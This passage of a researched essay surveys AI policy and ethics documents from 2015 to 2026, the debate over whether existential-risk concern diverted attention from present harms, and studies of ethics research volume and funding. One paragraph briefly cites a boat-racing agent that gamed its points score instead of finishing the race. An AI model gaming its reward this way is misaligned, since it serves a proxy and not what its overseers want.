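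AI100's *AI Policy, Now and in the Future* also warns about wealth, because a few large corporations held most of the expertise and data. The panel made three recommendations: to acquire technical expertise in AI at every level of government, to remove obstacles to research on fairness, security and privacy, and to spend more on studying AI's social effects.

The White House held five public workshops in 2016 and received 161 written comments. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute published a selection in *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016). The selection shows how differently people understood the question, but not how common each opinion was, because the institute chose comments that dealt with its own concerns. The US Chamber of Commerce wrote that fears of rogue AI assumed machines could become sentient, though Bostrom's argument does not require sentience.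 The Niskanen Center, a think tank, told officials to avoid alarming language about a speculative risk, but approved of AI safety research. The AI society AAAI wrote that most researchers were sceptical about superintelligence. It also wanted a discipline of AI safety engineering, and suggested that the government consider limiting the speed and scale of machine decisions in some settings so that people could supervise them. An engineer at Boeing was more pessimistic, and wrote that general AI had "dubious benefits and ominous consequences".

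The National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) advised regulators to start from existing rules and to consider the risks that AI would reduce in a product as well as those it would add. It said that concerns about superintelligence "should have little impact on current policy", because the government should do almost exactly the same things whether or not those concerns were justified. It argued that work on current problems of security, privacy and safety would prepare people for more extreme ones.

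This was a reasonable argument in 2016, when the remedies under discussion were research and expertise, which help whether or not the extreme risk is real. It fails once someone proposes a measure that makes sense only if the risk is real, such as a limit on training more capable models. The argument also depended on there being time to change course. The officials reported a consensus among private-sector experts that general AI was at least decades away, but their footnote gave a range of expert opinion that started at 2030, only 14 years later. President Obama told Wired that people should watch for signs of general intelligence, and that if it took three or five decades, "our kids, or our grandkids" would see it coming and work out what to do.

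The officials had asked researchers what those signs might be. Some expected a single method to do work that had required several, or a program to use what it had learned from one task in many others. Language models had largely done both by the time GPT-3 came out in 2020. Another suggested sign, a robot that does all routine housecleaning as well as a person, has not appeared.

Robohub's *White House releases reports focusing on opportunities and challenges of AI* (2016) observed that the government had left most of the bigger questions to future legislators, and that "more research is needed" was a key phrase. In December, a month before the administration left office, the White House released *Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy* (2016), which repeated both the 47% and the 9% estimates of jobs at risk and recommended training and more help for displaced workers.

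By 2019 "trustworthy" had become more common than "beneficial" in official documents. That April, 52 experts appointed by the European Commission published *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*. *Ethics Guidelines* lists seven requirements, including human oversight, privacy and accountability, and provides a long checklist for developers. Superintelligence appears only in a footnote, with a remark that many people consider such concerns unrealistic. In May, 42 governments adopted the OECD's principles on AI, the first that governments had agreed on together. Half of the text covers how companies should behave, and the other half covers how governments should encourage AI, for example by funding research.

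| Document | Main benefits | Main risks | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research letter and agenda, January 2015 | Possible end of disease and poverty | "Pitfalls" in the letter; unemployment, weapons and loss of control in the agenda | Research |
| Weapons letter, July 2015 | Safer battlefields for civilians, other uses of AI | Arms race, terrorism, backlash against AI | International ban |
| AI100, 2016 | Better transport, healthcare and education | Bias, loss of privacy, concentrated wealth, excessive regulation | Expertise in government, research, flexible rules |
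| White House, 2016 | Lives saved on roads, economic growth | Unfair decisions, accidents, inequality | Existing regulators, research, training |
| Asilomar principles, 2017 | Shared prosperity | Arms race, misaligned goals, existential risk | Voluntary principles, research |
| EU expert group, 2019 | Well-being, better healthcare, help with climate change | Discrimination, surveillance, manipulation | Voluntary requirements and a checklist |
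| OECD, 2019 | Inclusive growth, sustainable development | Violations of rights, unsafe systems | Voluntary principles, public investment |

The documents list nearly the same benefits, but the risks they list depend a good deal on who wrote them. Only the weapons letter calls for a ban. All of the documents mention both gains and dangers, but none tries to weigh total gains against total losses. The White House officials wrote that smart vehicles might save hundreds of thousands of lives a year, but did not say how much danger elsewhere would be worth accepting in return.

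### What 84 guidelines had in common

So many organisations published principles that researchers began to count them. For *The global landscape of AI ethics guidelines* (2019), Anna Jobin, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena of ETH Zurich searched the web, followed references from one document to another, and found 84 sets of guidelines, 88% of them published after 2016. They coded the text by hand and grouped the codes under 11 principles.

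Transparency appeared in 73 of the 84 guidelines, justice or fairness in 68, and responsibility in 60. Avoiding harm also appeared in 60, compared with 41 for doing good, so harm prevention received more attention than benefits. No principle appeared in all of them, and sustainability appeared in only 14 and solidarity in six. The United States and Britain had produced more than a third of the guidelines, while Africa and South America were represented only through international organisations.

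Some of the agreement comes from how broad the categories are. Demands that companies publish their source code and that chatbots be identified as machines both count as transparency, though a company could easily accept the second and refuse the first. Jobin and colleagues emphasised this, and found that the documents differed on what each principle meant, why it mattered, whom it applied to and how it should be carried out. Jessica Fjeld, who led a similar study of 36 documents at Harvard, also saw agreement at a general level, telling the Berkman Klein Center (2020) of "such a convergence around general themes".

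Thilo Hagendorff (2020), in *The Ethics of AI Ethics*, compared 22 major guidelines and looked for what was missing. About 80% covered accountability, privacy and fairness. He argued that engineers can offer technical solutions to these problems, and that the guidelines mostly left out the electricity AI uses, the poorly paid people who label its data, and the influence of industry funding on research. They also hardly ever mentioned existential risk. Hagendorff thought this was because computer scientists had written most of them, and claimed that real experts considered human-level AI a rather absurd idea. The surveys of researchers contradict this claim. The combined forecast in 2016 gave human-level AI an even chance of arriving by 2061.

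Hagendorff also doubted that principles change what people do. He cited an experiment by Andrew McNamara and colleagues (2018), who gave 63 students and 105 professional programmers 11 stories involving ethical decisions. Those who were first shown a professional code of ethics answered no differently from the rest. However, reading a code once is a weak intervention, and a company that checks compliance might get a different result.

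### The charge of ethics washing

In *Better, Nicer, Clearer, Fairer* (2019), Daniel Greene, Anna Lauren Hoffmann and Luke Stark raised a more basic objection. They examined the assumptions behind seven prominent statements of AI ethics, including that of the Partnership on AI, and found that the statements presented AI as inevitable and as something experts should design well. This left room to discuss how to build a system, but not whether to build it. The criticism closely fits the 2015 research letter, since "beneficial AI" assumes that there will be AI, but it does not fit the weapons letter or the protest over Project Maven.

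Other critics accused companies of "ethics washing", which meant publishing principles to look responsible and to discourage governments from passing laws. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher in the EU's expert group, made this charge in a newspaper article published the same day as the group's guidelines. According to Metzinger, only four of the group's 52 members were ethicists. He had helped to draft a list of "red lines", uses that Europe should never allow, such as lethal autonomous weapons and state scoring of citizens. Members from industry objected, and these uses appear in the final text as "critical concerns" instead.

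A second example for critics was the Partnership on AI, which Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft founded in 2016 to study good practice and to bring in academics and campaigners. The digital-rights group Access Now left in October 2020 and wrote that it had not seen the partnership change how its member companies behaved. Google also announced its own ethics council of outside advisers in March 2019, but dissolved it about a week later after thousands of employees protested against one of the members.

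The legal scholar Elettra Bietti replied in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing* (2020) that critics would be wrong to reject moral reasoning because companies had abused it, since people need ethical arguments to decide which laws to pass. Later events in Europe partly support her. The EU's AI Act of 2024 has binding rules on human oversight, data and accuracy that resemble the expert group's requirements, and it prohibits social scoring, one of Metzinger's red lines. But it exempts military systems, so it does not address another of his red lines, lethal autonomous weapons. Voluntary principles did not prevent regulation in this case, though companies may have signed them hoping they would.

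### Pauses, summits and a call for prohibition

In March 2023, four months after ChatGPT's release, the Future of Life Institute changed its recommendation. It published a letter calling on all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if they refused. The letter quotes the Asilomar principle about managing advanced AI with commensurate care, and says that nobody was doing so. It still describes a "flourishing future" with AI, but now one that would follow a delay. More than 31,000 people signed, including Elon Musk, who had registered his own AI company that same month, but no leading laboratory stopped training.

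Two months later the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, who had not signed that letter, signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety. It says that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and mentions no benefits or remedies. Its focus on a specific fear let people who disagreed about what to do sign the same text, as a vague goal had done in 2015 for people with different fears. An analysis written soon afterward for the California State Assembly quotes the sentence, then immediately reminds readers that AI might help to cure diseases and protect the environment.

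Governments took up the subject at a series of summits. At the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, acknowledged that the most capable models could cause "catastrophic" harm. In Seoul the next May, 16 companies promised to set limits on acceptable risk and not to develop or release any model they could not keep within those limits. The promise was voluntary, and each company chose its own limits.

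France used the AI Action Summit, held in Paris in February 2025, to announce investments. The American vice-president, J. D. Vance, told the delegates that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future. The United States and Britain refused to sign the final declaration. Vance had warned against excessive regulation, while the British government complained that the text did not deal adequately with national security. India organised the AI Impact Summit, held in New Delhi in February 2026, around "people, planet and progress", with much attention to what poorer countries could gain.

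The shared assessment of the evidence that world leaders requested at Bletchley continued, and its second edition, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, came out shortly before the Delhi summit. The report describes what general-purpose AI can do, what could go wrong and which safeguards exist, and leaves the choice of policy to governments. This edition added scenarios and forecasts, drawing on work by the OECD and the Forecasting Research Institute, to help policymakers understand the range of possible outcomes.

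By then, open letters were calling for much more. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025) called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support. At least 134,000 people have signed it, about twelve times as many as signed the 2015 research letter. The founders of DeepMind, the head of Facebook's AI laboratory and the chief executive of Nvidia signed the 2015 letter, but none of the heads of the leading AI companies had signed the new statement when it came out.

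## Whether concern about future AI drew attention from present harms

By 2016, open letters and conferences had made superintelligence a respectable subject, and some people who studied the harms of existing software thought it was drawing attention that their own subject needed. Superintelligence became known as a "long-term" concern, and problems such as biased software became known as "near-term" ones. The argument over which deserved more attention has gone on for ten years.

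### The charge in 2016 and 2017

Kate Crawford, who studied the social effects of AI at Microsoft, argued in *Artificial Intelligence's White Guy Problem* (New York Times, 2016) that "hand-wringing" about future AI was a distraction from real problems, mainly discrimination by software that sorts people into categories and decides which advertisements they see. She wrote that the warnings of people like Musk and Bostrom had attracted millions of dollars and led to many conferences. In closing lines that Boing Boing quoted, she wrote that the loudest voices on superintelligence belonged to affluent white men. A smarter machine was perhaps the biggest threat they faced, but people who already suffered from bias faced threats now.

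That October she and Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, took the argument further in *There is a blind spot in AI research* (Crawford and Calo, 2016), published in Nature. They complained that hospitals, courts and employers were already using AI, yet researchers had no agreed way to measure its lasting effects on people. One of their examples was a program that predicted which pneumonia patients would develop complications. It worked well for most patients but advised doctors to send people with asthma home, although asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. The hospital had always sent such patients straight to intensive care, so its records rarely showed them as needing further care. Another was Chicago's use of software to identify people likely to be involved in a shooting. According to a study they cited, this made those people more likely to attract police attention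 but did not reduce crime.

Crawford and Calo wanted researchers to study how a system affects all parties, starting before anyone has decided to build it, and they asked funders to pay for much more of this work. The phrase "distracting researchers", about fears for the future, appears in the summary above the article. In the article itself, they claimed that public debate had been dominated by hypothetical cases, such as a robot takeover and the trolley problem, in which a person must choose whether to divert a runaway trolley from five people towards one. They did not count articles, grants or researchers, so the claim rests on the impressions of two well-placed observers.

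In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, Calo (2017) did not expect AI to threaten humanity's existence in the foreseeable future, but accepted that even a remote chance would justify some attention. He objected to disproportionate attention, which could distract policymakers and discourage investment in research on AI's present effects. He thought the best argument against dwelling on superintelligence was the opportunity cost, the value of what people could otherwise do with the same time and money. He borrowed the phrase "AI Policy Winter" from the information scientist Solon Barocas, who feared a policy equivalent of the "AI winters" in which funders had lost interest in the field.

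Crawford and Calo made one claim about money and another about attention. Crawford at most implied a third in the remark about affluent men, that talk of superintelligence serves the companies that profit from present systems. Critics made this third claim openly after ChatGPT came out, and Hoes and Gilardi cite a 2023 Scientific American article by Alex Hanna and Emily Bender as an example.

Each claim needs its own evidence. For money, let $\Delta F$ be the increase in spending on future risks, $\Delta T$ the increase in total spending on AI's risks, and $\Delta P$ the change in spending on present harms. Then

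$$\Delta P = \Delta T - \Delta F$$

If concern about superintelligence brings in $10 million that nobody would otherwise have spent on AI's risks, total spending on those risks rises by $10 million and work on present harms loses no funding. If a foundation instead moves that sum from work on present harms within a fixed budget, the total stays the same and that work loses the full $10 million. Musk's $10 million for research grants in 2015 was a diversion only if he, or someone he influenced, would otherwise have paid for work on present harms.

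Evidence from 2016 only partly supports the claim that concern about future AI drew attention from present harms. The White House report, which came out the same week as the Nature article, and Stanford's AI100 report both gave superintelligence little weight, and newspaper articles on AI rarely had threats as their main topic. Only the discussion on Twitter clearly supports the claim.

### Attempts to reconcile the two sides

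Before the Nature article appeared, Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank, had already argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that people need not choose between addressing present and future dangers, because some actions available now would reduce both (Baum 2016). In *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, Baum (2018) called the two sides "presentists" and "futurists" but thought the division between "societalists", who care about AI's effects on society, and "intellectualists", who develop AI because it interests them, mattered more. An AI researcher who considers social effects someone else's job will ignore both Crawford's concerns and Bostrom's. Baum proposed that societalists work together to change the field's norms, do technical research that makes both present and future AI safer, and develop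 policy that covers both.

This is a good reason for the two sides to cooperate, but it does not address Calo's point that effort spent on one problem is unavailable for the other. Some work helps with only one of them. For example, checking whether a county's risk scores lead judges to jail the wrong people takes months and probably teaches us little about controlling a superintelligence.

*Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (2019), by Stephen Cave and Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University, called the perceived disconnect between the two sets of issues a mistake. The issues are connected technically as well as politically. The pneumonia program and OpenAI's boat-racing agent, for example, both did well on a measure that differed from what people wanted. The program learned which patients had needed more care under the hospital's existing rules instead of which patients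 were in danger, and the agent collected points instead of finishing the race. A method for finding such mismatches could be useful to a hospital now and to a laboratory with a much more capable system later.

Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, questioned the labels themselves. They found that writers often defined "near-term" by one standard and "long-term" by another. A guide to careers in AI policy, for instance, defined near-term issues as those society was already dealing with, and long-term ones as those that depend on much more advanced AI. This leaves no place for a harm that existing AI causes slowly. They identified four separate questions behind the labels:

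- **Capabilities.** Does the problem come from existing AI or from much more advanced systems?
- **Impacts.** Will the effects come soon or far in the future?
- **Certainty.** How well do people understand the problem?
- **Extremity.** How large could the harm be?

Each question has a range of answers, which can vary independently. The first two describe what a researcher studies. Prunkl and Whittlestone thought the other two were better understood as motives, since some people prefer problems they can be sure about and others prefer the largest possible ones. Moral beliefs also matter, since someone who thinks the worst-off people should come first has a reason to work on unfair software whatever they expect of superintelligence.

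### Mass surveillance as an example

Mass surveillance usually counts as a near-term concern because police already use face recognition. But the answers to the four questions range widely.

| Question | Nearer answer | Further answer |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Software that matches a face to a database | Software that combines every camera, purchase and message into a record of each person's life |
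| Impacts | A wrongful arrest this year | A generation that has never expected privacy |
| Certainty | Arrests that courts and reporters have documented | Whether surveillance could keep a government in power for a century |
| Extremity | Harm to one suspect and his family | Permanent loss of political freedom for most of humanity |

The wrongful arrest of Robert Williams in Detroit is a near-term concern by every measure. A lasting dictatorship that watches everyone is an uncertain and distant outcome, and if it were worldwide it could meet Bostrom's definition of an existential catastrophe. Yet it might not require AI much more advanced than today's.

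Calo described how ordinary software could lead in that direction. AI can infer intimate facts from information that people share freely, such as where they had lunch or what they bought. When he wrote, US law gave people little protection for what they did in public or for records they had given to a telephone company. The Supreme Court had ruled against police who attached a GPS tracker to a car without a valid warrant, and in 2018 it required a warrant for long-term location records from mobile phones. But the Court had held that nobody has a right to privacy in illegal goods. Calo thought judges might therefore allow software that searched everyone's data and reported only crimes, and he asked whether people would want to live under perfect enforcement of the law.

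The danger of government surveillance comes from AI that works well, so fixing the AI's errors would not remove it. If engineers make face recognition as accurate for Black people as for white people, police will arrest fewer innocent people, but a government will also find it easier to track everyone. Two "near-term" aims, preventing wrongful arrests and limiting surveillance, can therefore conflict. But a lawyer who wants to protect demonstrators this year and a philosopher who fears permanent tyranny might support the same limit on police cameras.

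Prunkl and Whittlestone classified most of their research as work on the medium- and long-term effects of present or slightly better AI, which they thought others had neglected. Researchers can use their scheme to find such gaps, but not to decide how to divide a budget between a documented harm and a speculative but much larger one.

### Experiments on readers

Researchers have tested the part of the charge about public attention most directly. Hoes and Gilardi ran three online experiments in 2024, with 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. They recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and balanced the samples by gender and political ideology. Participants saw five headlines with short introductions, all about existential risks, all about immediate harms or all about benefits.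 A control group saw none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that differences in writing would not affect the answers.

Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing each kind of outcome. After the first experiment, the researchers realised that this question mixed up how probable a harm was with how serious it would be, so in later experiments they asked about likelihood and impact separately. The table gives the average change in ratings among people who saw the headlines about existential risk.

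| What people rated | First or second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing existential harm (1–5) | +0.28 | +0.25 |
| AI's capability of causing immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18 | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | −0.42 | +0.11 |

If headlines about extinction distracted people, the numbers in the last three rows should be negative, but only one is. That fall of 0.42 is the best evidence for distraction, and it narrowly missed statistical significance after an adjustment for the number of hypotheses. The adjustment matters because Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and about three or four would pass the usual 5% test by chance even if none of the effects were real. The fall disappeared when they repeated the measurement with a larger sample. The reported p-value of 0.45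 for the third experiment implies a 95% confidence interval from about −0.2 to +0.4, so a fall as large as 0.42 is unlikely there.

Participants in the third experiment thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones but rated the two as about equally serious if they happened, even though an existential harm would mean the end of humanity. People may use a ten-point scale to express general concern rather than to compare numbers of deaths.

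The experiments are fairly good evidence against one form of distraction, in which thinking about extinction makes biased software seem trivial. That effect should have been easiest to find just after people had read five headlines about extinction. But Crawford and Calo were worried about scarce things, such as newspaper space, research money and officials' time. The experiments measured ratings, which are not limited in this way because a participant can give every danger a 10. A newspaper that prints a story about superintelligence may have to drop one about face recognition, and its readers then never learn about the second problem. An experiment that shows people extra headlines and asks about both problems cannot detect this.

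By 2024 the participants had also lived through more than a year of heavy coverage of ChatGPT. The control group saw no headlines during the experiment, but many of its members must have seen similar ones before. The comparison therefore measures the effect of a little more exposure, not what people would have thought if the debate had never happened.

Hoes told the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of attention to present ones, a suitably limited conclusion. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, went too far in treating the result as proof that the charge of distraction "simply is not true".

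Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), from organisations that work on public engagement and policy, tested messages about AI and reported that those about jobs, relationships and mental health raised more concern than those about extinction. They argued that campaigns about extinction had failed to produce lasting public pressure, partly because people avoid thinking about death and find exponential growth hard to imagine. If they are right, messages about extinction are unlikely to have drawn much public attention away from other issues. However, some of the experts on AI and its portrayal interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* thought that stories about superintelligence distracted people. One pointed out that such stories are vivid and easy to tell, whether or not superintelligence is the greatest risk.

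### Two research communities

Crawford and Calo's readers in *Nature* were mostly scientists, and researchers might be easier to distract than the public because they choose one subject and work on it for years. *AI Development for the Public Interest* (Andrus, Dean and colleagues, 2021) described AI safety and fair machine learning as separate fields that had much in common but learned little from each other. Safety researchers worried about extinction and borrowed ideas from economics and game theory, while fairness researchers worried about inequality and drew on law and sociology. Fairness researchers also had their own conference, while safety researchers mostly met at workshops within larger ones.

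In *Mind the Gap!* (2025), Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller measured the separation between AI safety and AI ethics researchers, using 6,442 papers from twelve machine-learning and language-processing conferences between 2020 and 2025. More than 80% of collaborations were within one community, and about 5% of the papers accounted for over 85% of the links between the two.

Some of that separation would exist even if people chose partners at random. If one community contains a share $s$ of all researchers, the expected share of collaborations within a community is

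$$s^2 + (1-s)^2$$

The share of collaborations expected within communities by chance is 50% if the two are equal in size, but 68% if one is four times as large as the other. The 80% figure therefore shows a real divide, though perhaps a smaller one than it suggests. Specialists in any field also tend to work with their own colleagues. The fields' reliance on so few papers for most of their contact is more worrying, because that contact could end if a few people changed jobs.

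Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, looked instead at what safety researchers study. They searched two databases of mainly peer-reviewed work in November 2023, followed references from 11 influential papers, and narrowed almost 2,800 results to 383. Terms that appeared together in titles and abstracts formed four clusters, about the social aims of safety, reinforcement learning, the reliability of classifiers, and deliberate attacks on AI systems. The problem studied most often was noisy or unusual data, which matters for any medical or industrial system in use today. "Undesirable behaviour", which included work on whether an advanced agent would accept correction, was the least common of the eight types of problem.

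On this evidence, published safety research hardly neglected existing systems. But the search used terms such as "safe" and "robust", so it was bound to find many papers on ordinary engineering. It omitted "fair" and "bias", and it left out most preprints and the online forums where people discuss superintelligence at length. Work that makes a classifier reliable also isn't the social research that Crawford and Calo wanted, since even a reliable program can help police to watch the wrong neighbourhood.

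Some philosophers think that separating AI safety from work on present harms is itself harmful. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, argued that any research aimed at reducing harm from AI should count as AI safety, including work on bias and privacy. Their reason is that a field's name affects who gets grants and whom governments invite as experts. Using one name would make it harder to leave a whole group of researchers out of the discussion, though it would not make the grants larger.

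None of these studies tracked whether money or people moved from one field to the other. They show that the communities are separate and that much safety work concerns present systems, but the claim that one community's growth held back the other remains untested.

### Lawmakers and companies

Critics made the charge again in 2023, when political leaders began to talk about extinction. Nature published an editorial telling people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI posed risks today. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to the editorial, noted that existential risk had by then come up in the White House, in Downing Street and in the European Parliament. These discussions were a much better reason to worry that lawmakers would be distracted than anything in 2016.

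Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) argued that stories about existential risk were already shaping policy. They cited a speech in which Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the warning about extinction. They also cited SB 1047, a Californian bill that the Center for AI Safety had helped to draft, which would have required developers of the largest models to guard against catastrophic harms. They reported critics' view that such bills had steered American debate towards speculative threats and away from present ones.

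They did not test whether concern about future AI drew legislators' attention from present harms. They reviewed 81 academic papers on existential risk and found many bold claims with little support, and little interest in companies, infrastructure or politics. This criticism of the papers cannot show what legislators would otherwise have done. One of their political examples also counts against their claim. They wrote that the investor Marc Andreessen and Vice-President Vance had helped to move existential risk to the centre of American policy, but Andreessen has ridiculed the idea, and Vance dismissed such worries at the Paris summit.

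The legislative record of 2024 and 2025 gives little support to the claim that concern about future AI drew attention from present harms. In September 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a California bill on catastrophic risks, partly because it regulated models based on their size and cost rather than on whether people used them for important decisions or with sensitive data. He signed more than a dozen other AI bills at about the same time, several on deepfakes. Colorado had passed a law against algorithmic discrimination that May, and the EU's AI Act has extensive rules for uses such as hiring and policing. California did pass a narrower law on catastrophic risks in 2025. Legislators could evidently deal with both subjects, though nobody can know what other bills they might have written in the time they spent on SB 1047. A proper test would compare hearings, bills and laws on present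 harms in many legislatures, before and after their members began to discuss extinction.

The claim about companies' interests is also untested, and it fits the late 2010s badly. People with the most to gain from existing AI often dismissed the danger from future AI, as Zuckerberg did, and Ng while he was at Baidu. When critics found bias in products from Northpointe and Amazon, the companies disputed the critics' methods and did not try to change the subject to superintelligence.

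The claim that AI companies promoted talk of extinction for their own benefit fits 2023 better than the late 2010s. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the statement on extinction, which committed them to nothing and implied that their products were extraordinarily powerful. But talk of extinction also helped to produce SB 1047, a California bill that OpenAI publicly opposed in 2024, which suggests that the talk was not simply a way to protect the company from regulation. A company might still have welcomed it because it expected to influence the rules that followed. To find out, researchers would need to know what companies asked lawmakers for in private, and whether they mentioned extinction when they asked.

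## Whether research on AI's impacts kept pace with machine learning

Critics who said that AI's social effects were neglected were making a claim about proportions. Machine learning grew so fast in the 2010s that nearly every topic within it grew too, including safety and ethics. If the number of papers on a topic grows by a factor $g$ while the whole field grows by a factor $G$, the topic's share changes by

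$$\frac{s_{\text{later}}}{s_{\text{earlier}}} = \frac{g}{G}$$

If a field publishes 10 ethics papers out of 1,000, and later 40 out of 4,000, the number of ethics papers has quadrupled, but their share is still 1%.

### Papers and people up to 2019

AI research as a whole grew steeply, though estimates of the increase vary with the start date and with what counts as an AI paper. *The AI Index 2019 Annual Report* (Perrault, Shoham and colleagues, 2019) found that AI's share of the world's peer-reviewed research had tripled in 20 years, reaching 3% of journal articles and 9% of conference papers in 2018. Total scientific output more than doubled over the same period, so the number of AI papers probably rose at least sixfold. The index's 2017 edition reported more than ninefold growth since 1996. On the main website where AI researchers post papers before review, the number of papers grew twentyfold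 between 2010 and 2019, according to VentureBeat's *AI Index 2019 assesses global AI research investment and impact* (2019).

Attendance at NeurIPS, the largest AI conference (called NIPS until 2018), grew about eightfold between 2012 and 2019. VentureBeat's *AI Weekly NeurIPS proves machine learning at scale is hard* (2019) reported that about 13,000 people came in 2019 and that tickets for the 2018 meeting had sold out in 12 minutes.

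Prates, Avelar and Lamb (2018), in *On Quantifying and Understanding the Role of Ethics in AI Research*, tried to measure how much of this growing literature dealt with ethics. They searched the titles of 110,108 papers for 28 terms, such as "privacy", "accountability" and "unemployment", and removed matches unrelated to ethics. At the leading AI and robotics conferences, they never found more than about 12 matches per 1,000 titles in any five-year period. The rate rose at two broad AI conferences but showed no clear trend at the machine-learning conferences NIPS and ICML.

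The list of terms is a weak point. It left out "fair" and "safety", and included "bias" only in the phrase "machine bias", so it would have missed both *Gender Shades* and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. It did include "fooled" and "secure", which appear in papers about tricking image classifiers. Searching only titles is another problem. Prates and colleagues calculated that an ethics term in an abstract had only about a one in nine chance of also being in the title, so searching abstracts should find far more papers. Yet they reported almost no difference when they included abstracts, and it is hard to see how both results can be right. The true share could easily have been several times higher than 1%, though still small.

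AI Index (2021) extended the same method and reported a similar result. The number of conference papers with ethics terms in their titles had increased significantly since 2015, but the average number of matches per paper was still low.

Some research on AI's impacts appeared at new specialist conferences. In February 2018, researchers held the first Conference on Fairness, Accountability and Transparency in New York, which grew out of workshops that had begun in 2014. Buolamwini and Gebru presented *Gender Shades* there. The first conference on AI, Ethics and Society took place in New Orleans the same month. These conferences probably increased the total amount of research on the subject, but they also drew papers away from the big machine-learning conferences. Counts of papers at NIPS and ICML are therefore better evidence of how much ethics research an ordinary machine-learning researcher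 came across than of how much existed.

Yampolskiy and Spellchecker estimated in 2016 that only about 100 people in the world worked full time on AI safety, equal to 1% of the roughly 10,000 scientists working on AI. They thought that only about a dozen of the 100 had formal training in a relevant field, such as computer science or psychology. Both totals are guesses. The 10,000 figure came from a 2014 estimate and was probably too low, since more people than that attended a single conference in 2019, so the 1% was probably too high. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh looked at mostly peer-reviewed papers on AI safety and found that the number published each year had been growing since 2016.

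### Money

The Future of Life Institute began to spend Elon Musk's $10 million in July 2015. It gave about $7 million to 37 teams, chosen from nearly 300 applicants. A little over $1 million of this came from the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation. Russell received a grant for work on machines that learn what people value. Other teams studied AI's effects on the economy, how a program could explain its decisions, and how to keep weapons under human control. Some of the money raised because of fears about superintelligence therefore paid for work on what people called near-term concerns.

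Other donors paid for such work directly. In January 2017, the Knight Foundation, the Omidyar Network, the LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman and others set up a $27 million fund for the ethics and governance of AI, based at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The fund was nearly four times what the Future of Life Institute had given out in 2015. Sebastian Farquhar of the Centre for Effective Altruism estimated that spending on AI safety research in 2016 was about $6.6 million.

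Funding for AI safety is hard to total because grants can also support other work. In March 2017, Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million over three years, mainly to gain a say in how the laboratory approached safety. If all of this counted as safety funding, it would be the largest such grant mentioned here, but OpenAI spent much of its budget on making AI more capable.

These sums were tiny compared with commercial investment. According to Perrault and colleagues, investment in AI start-ups rose from $1.3 billion in 2010 to $40.4 billion in 2018. If donors had spent $100 million on safety and ethics in 2018, more than all the grants above combined, that would have been 0.25% of the start-up investment. Start-ups also pay for offices and sales staff, so this comparison overstates the gap in research spending. Companies that used AI were not making up the difference. In a 2019 survey of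 large companies, 58% had adopted AI in at least one part of the business, but only 13% said they were taking steps against unfairness, such as biased algorithms.

### What the most influential papers discussed

For *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues (2021) read 100 papers closely to see whether papers on other subjects mention ethics at all, which counting titles can't show. They chose the most-cited papers from NeurIPS and ICML in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019 because such papers show what the field rewards and what younger researchers imitate.

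Six researchers read the abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion of each paper, more than 3,500 sentences in all, and noted every quality presented as desirable. They began with a few ethical principles from earlier work and added values as they found them. They also graded how far each paper connected its work to a need in society and how far it discussed possible harm.

| | Share of the 100 papers |
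|---|---|
| Did not mention a social need | 68% |
| Mentioned a need without justifying the connection | 17% |
| Justified the connection to some extent | 11% |
| Justified it rigorously | 4% |
| Did not mention any possible harm | 98% |

Of the two remaining papers, one mentioned the possibility of harm and the other discussed it. Performance was a value in 96 papers, the ability to generalise in 89 and efficiency in 84. No paper mentioned justice or autonomy. The share of papers with at least one author from a company rose from 24% in 2008–09 to 55% in 2018–19.

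Pairs of researchers independently coded 40% of the papers and agreed 87% of the time about which values were present. This sounds better than it is, because most sentences express few of the values on a long list, and two people who leave most boxes empty will usually agree. A statistic called kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. It was only moderate for the values, at 0.45, but higher for the grades on social need (0.60) and harm (0.79), so the figures in the table are more reliable than the list of values.

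The sample is less typical of machine learning than the 98% figure suggests on its own. The most-cited papers tend to describe general methods, such as a faster way to train any network, whose social harms are hard to discuss in much detail. Half the sample also dates from before deep learning took off. Still, the result contrasts with the surveys of researchers. In 2016, nearly half of respondents wanted society to put more effort into reducing AI's risks, yet researchers could write the field's most-cited papers without mentioning any.

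### NeurIPS asks every author about harm

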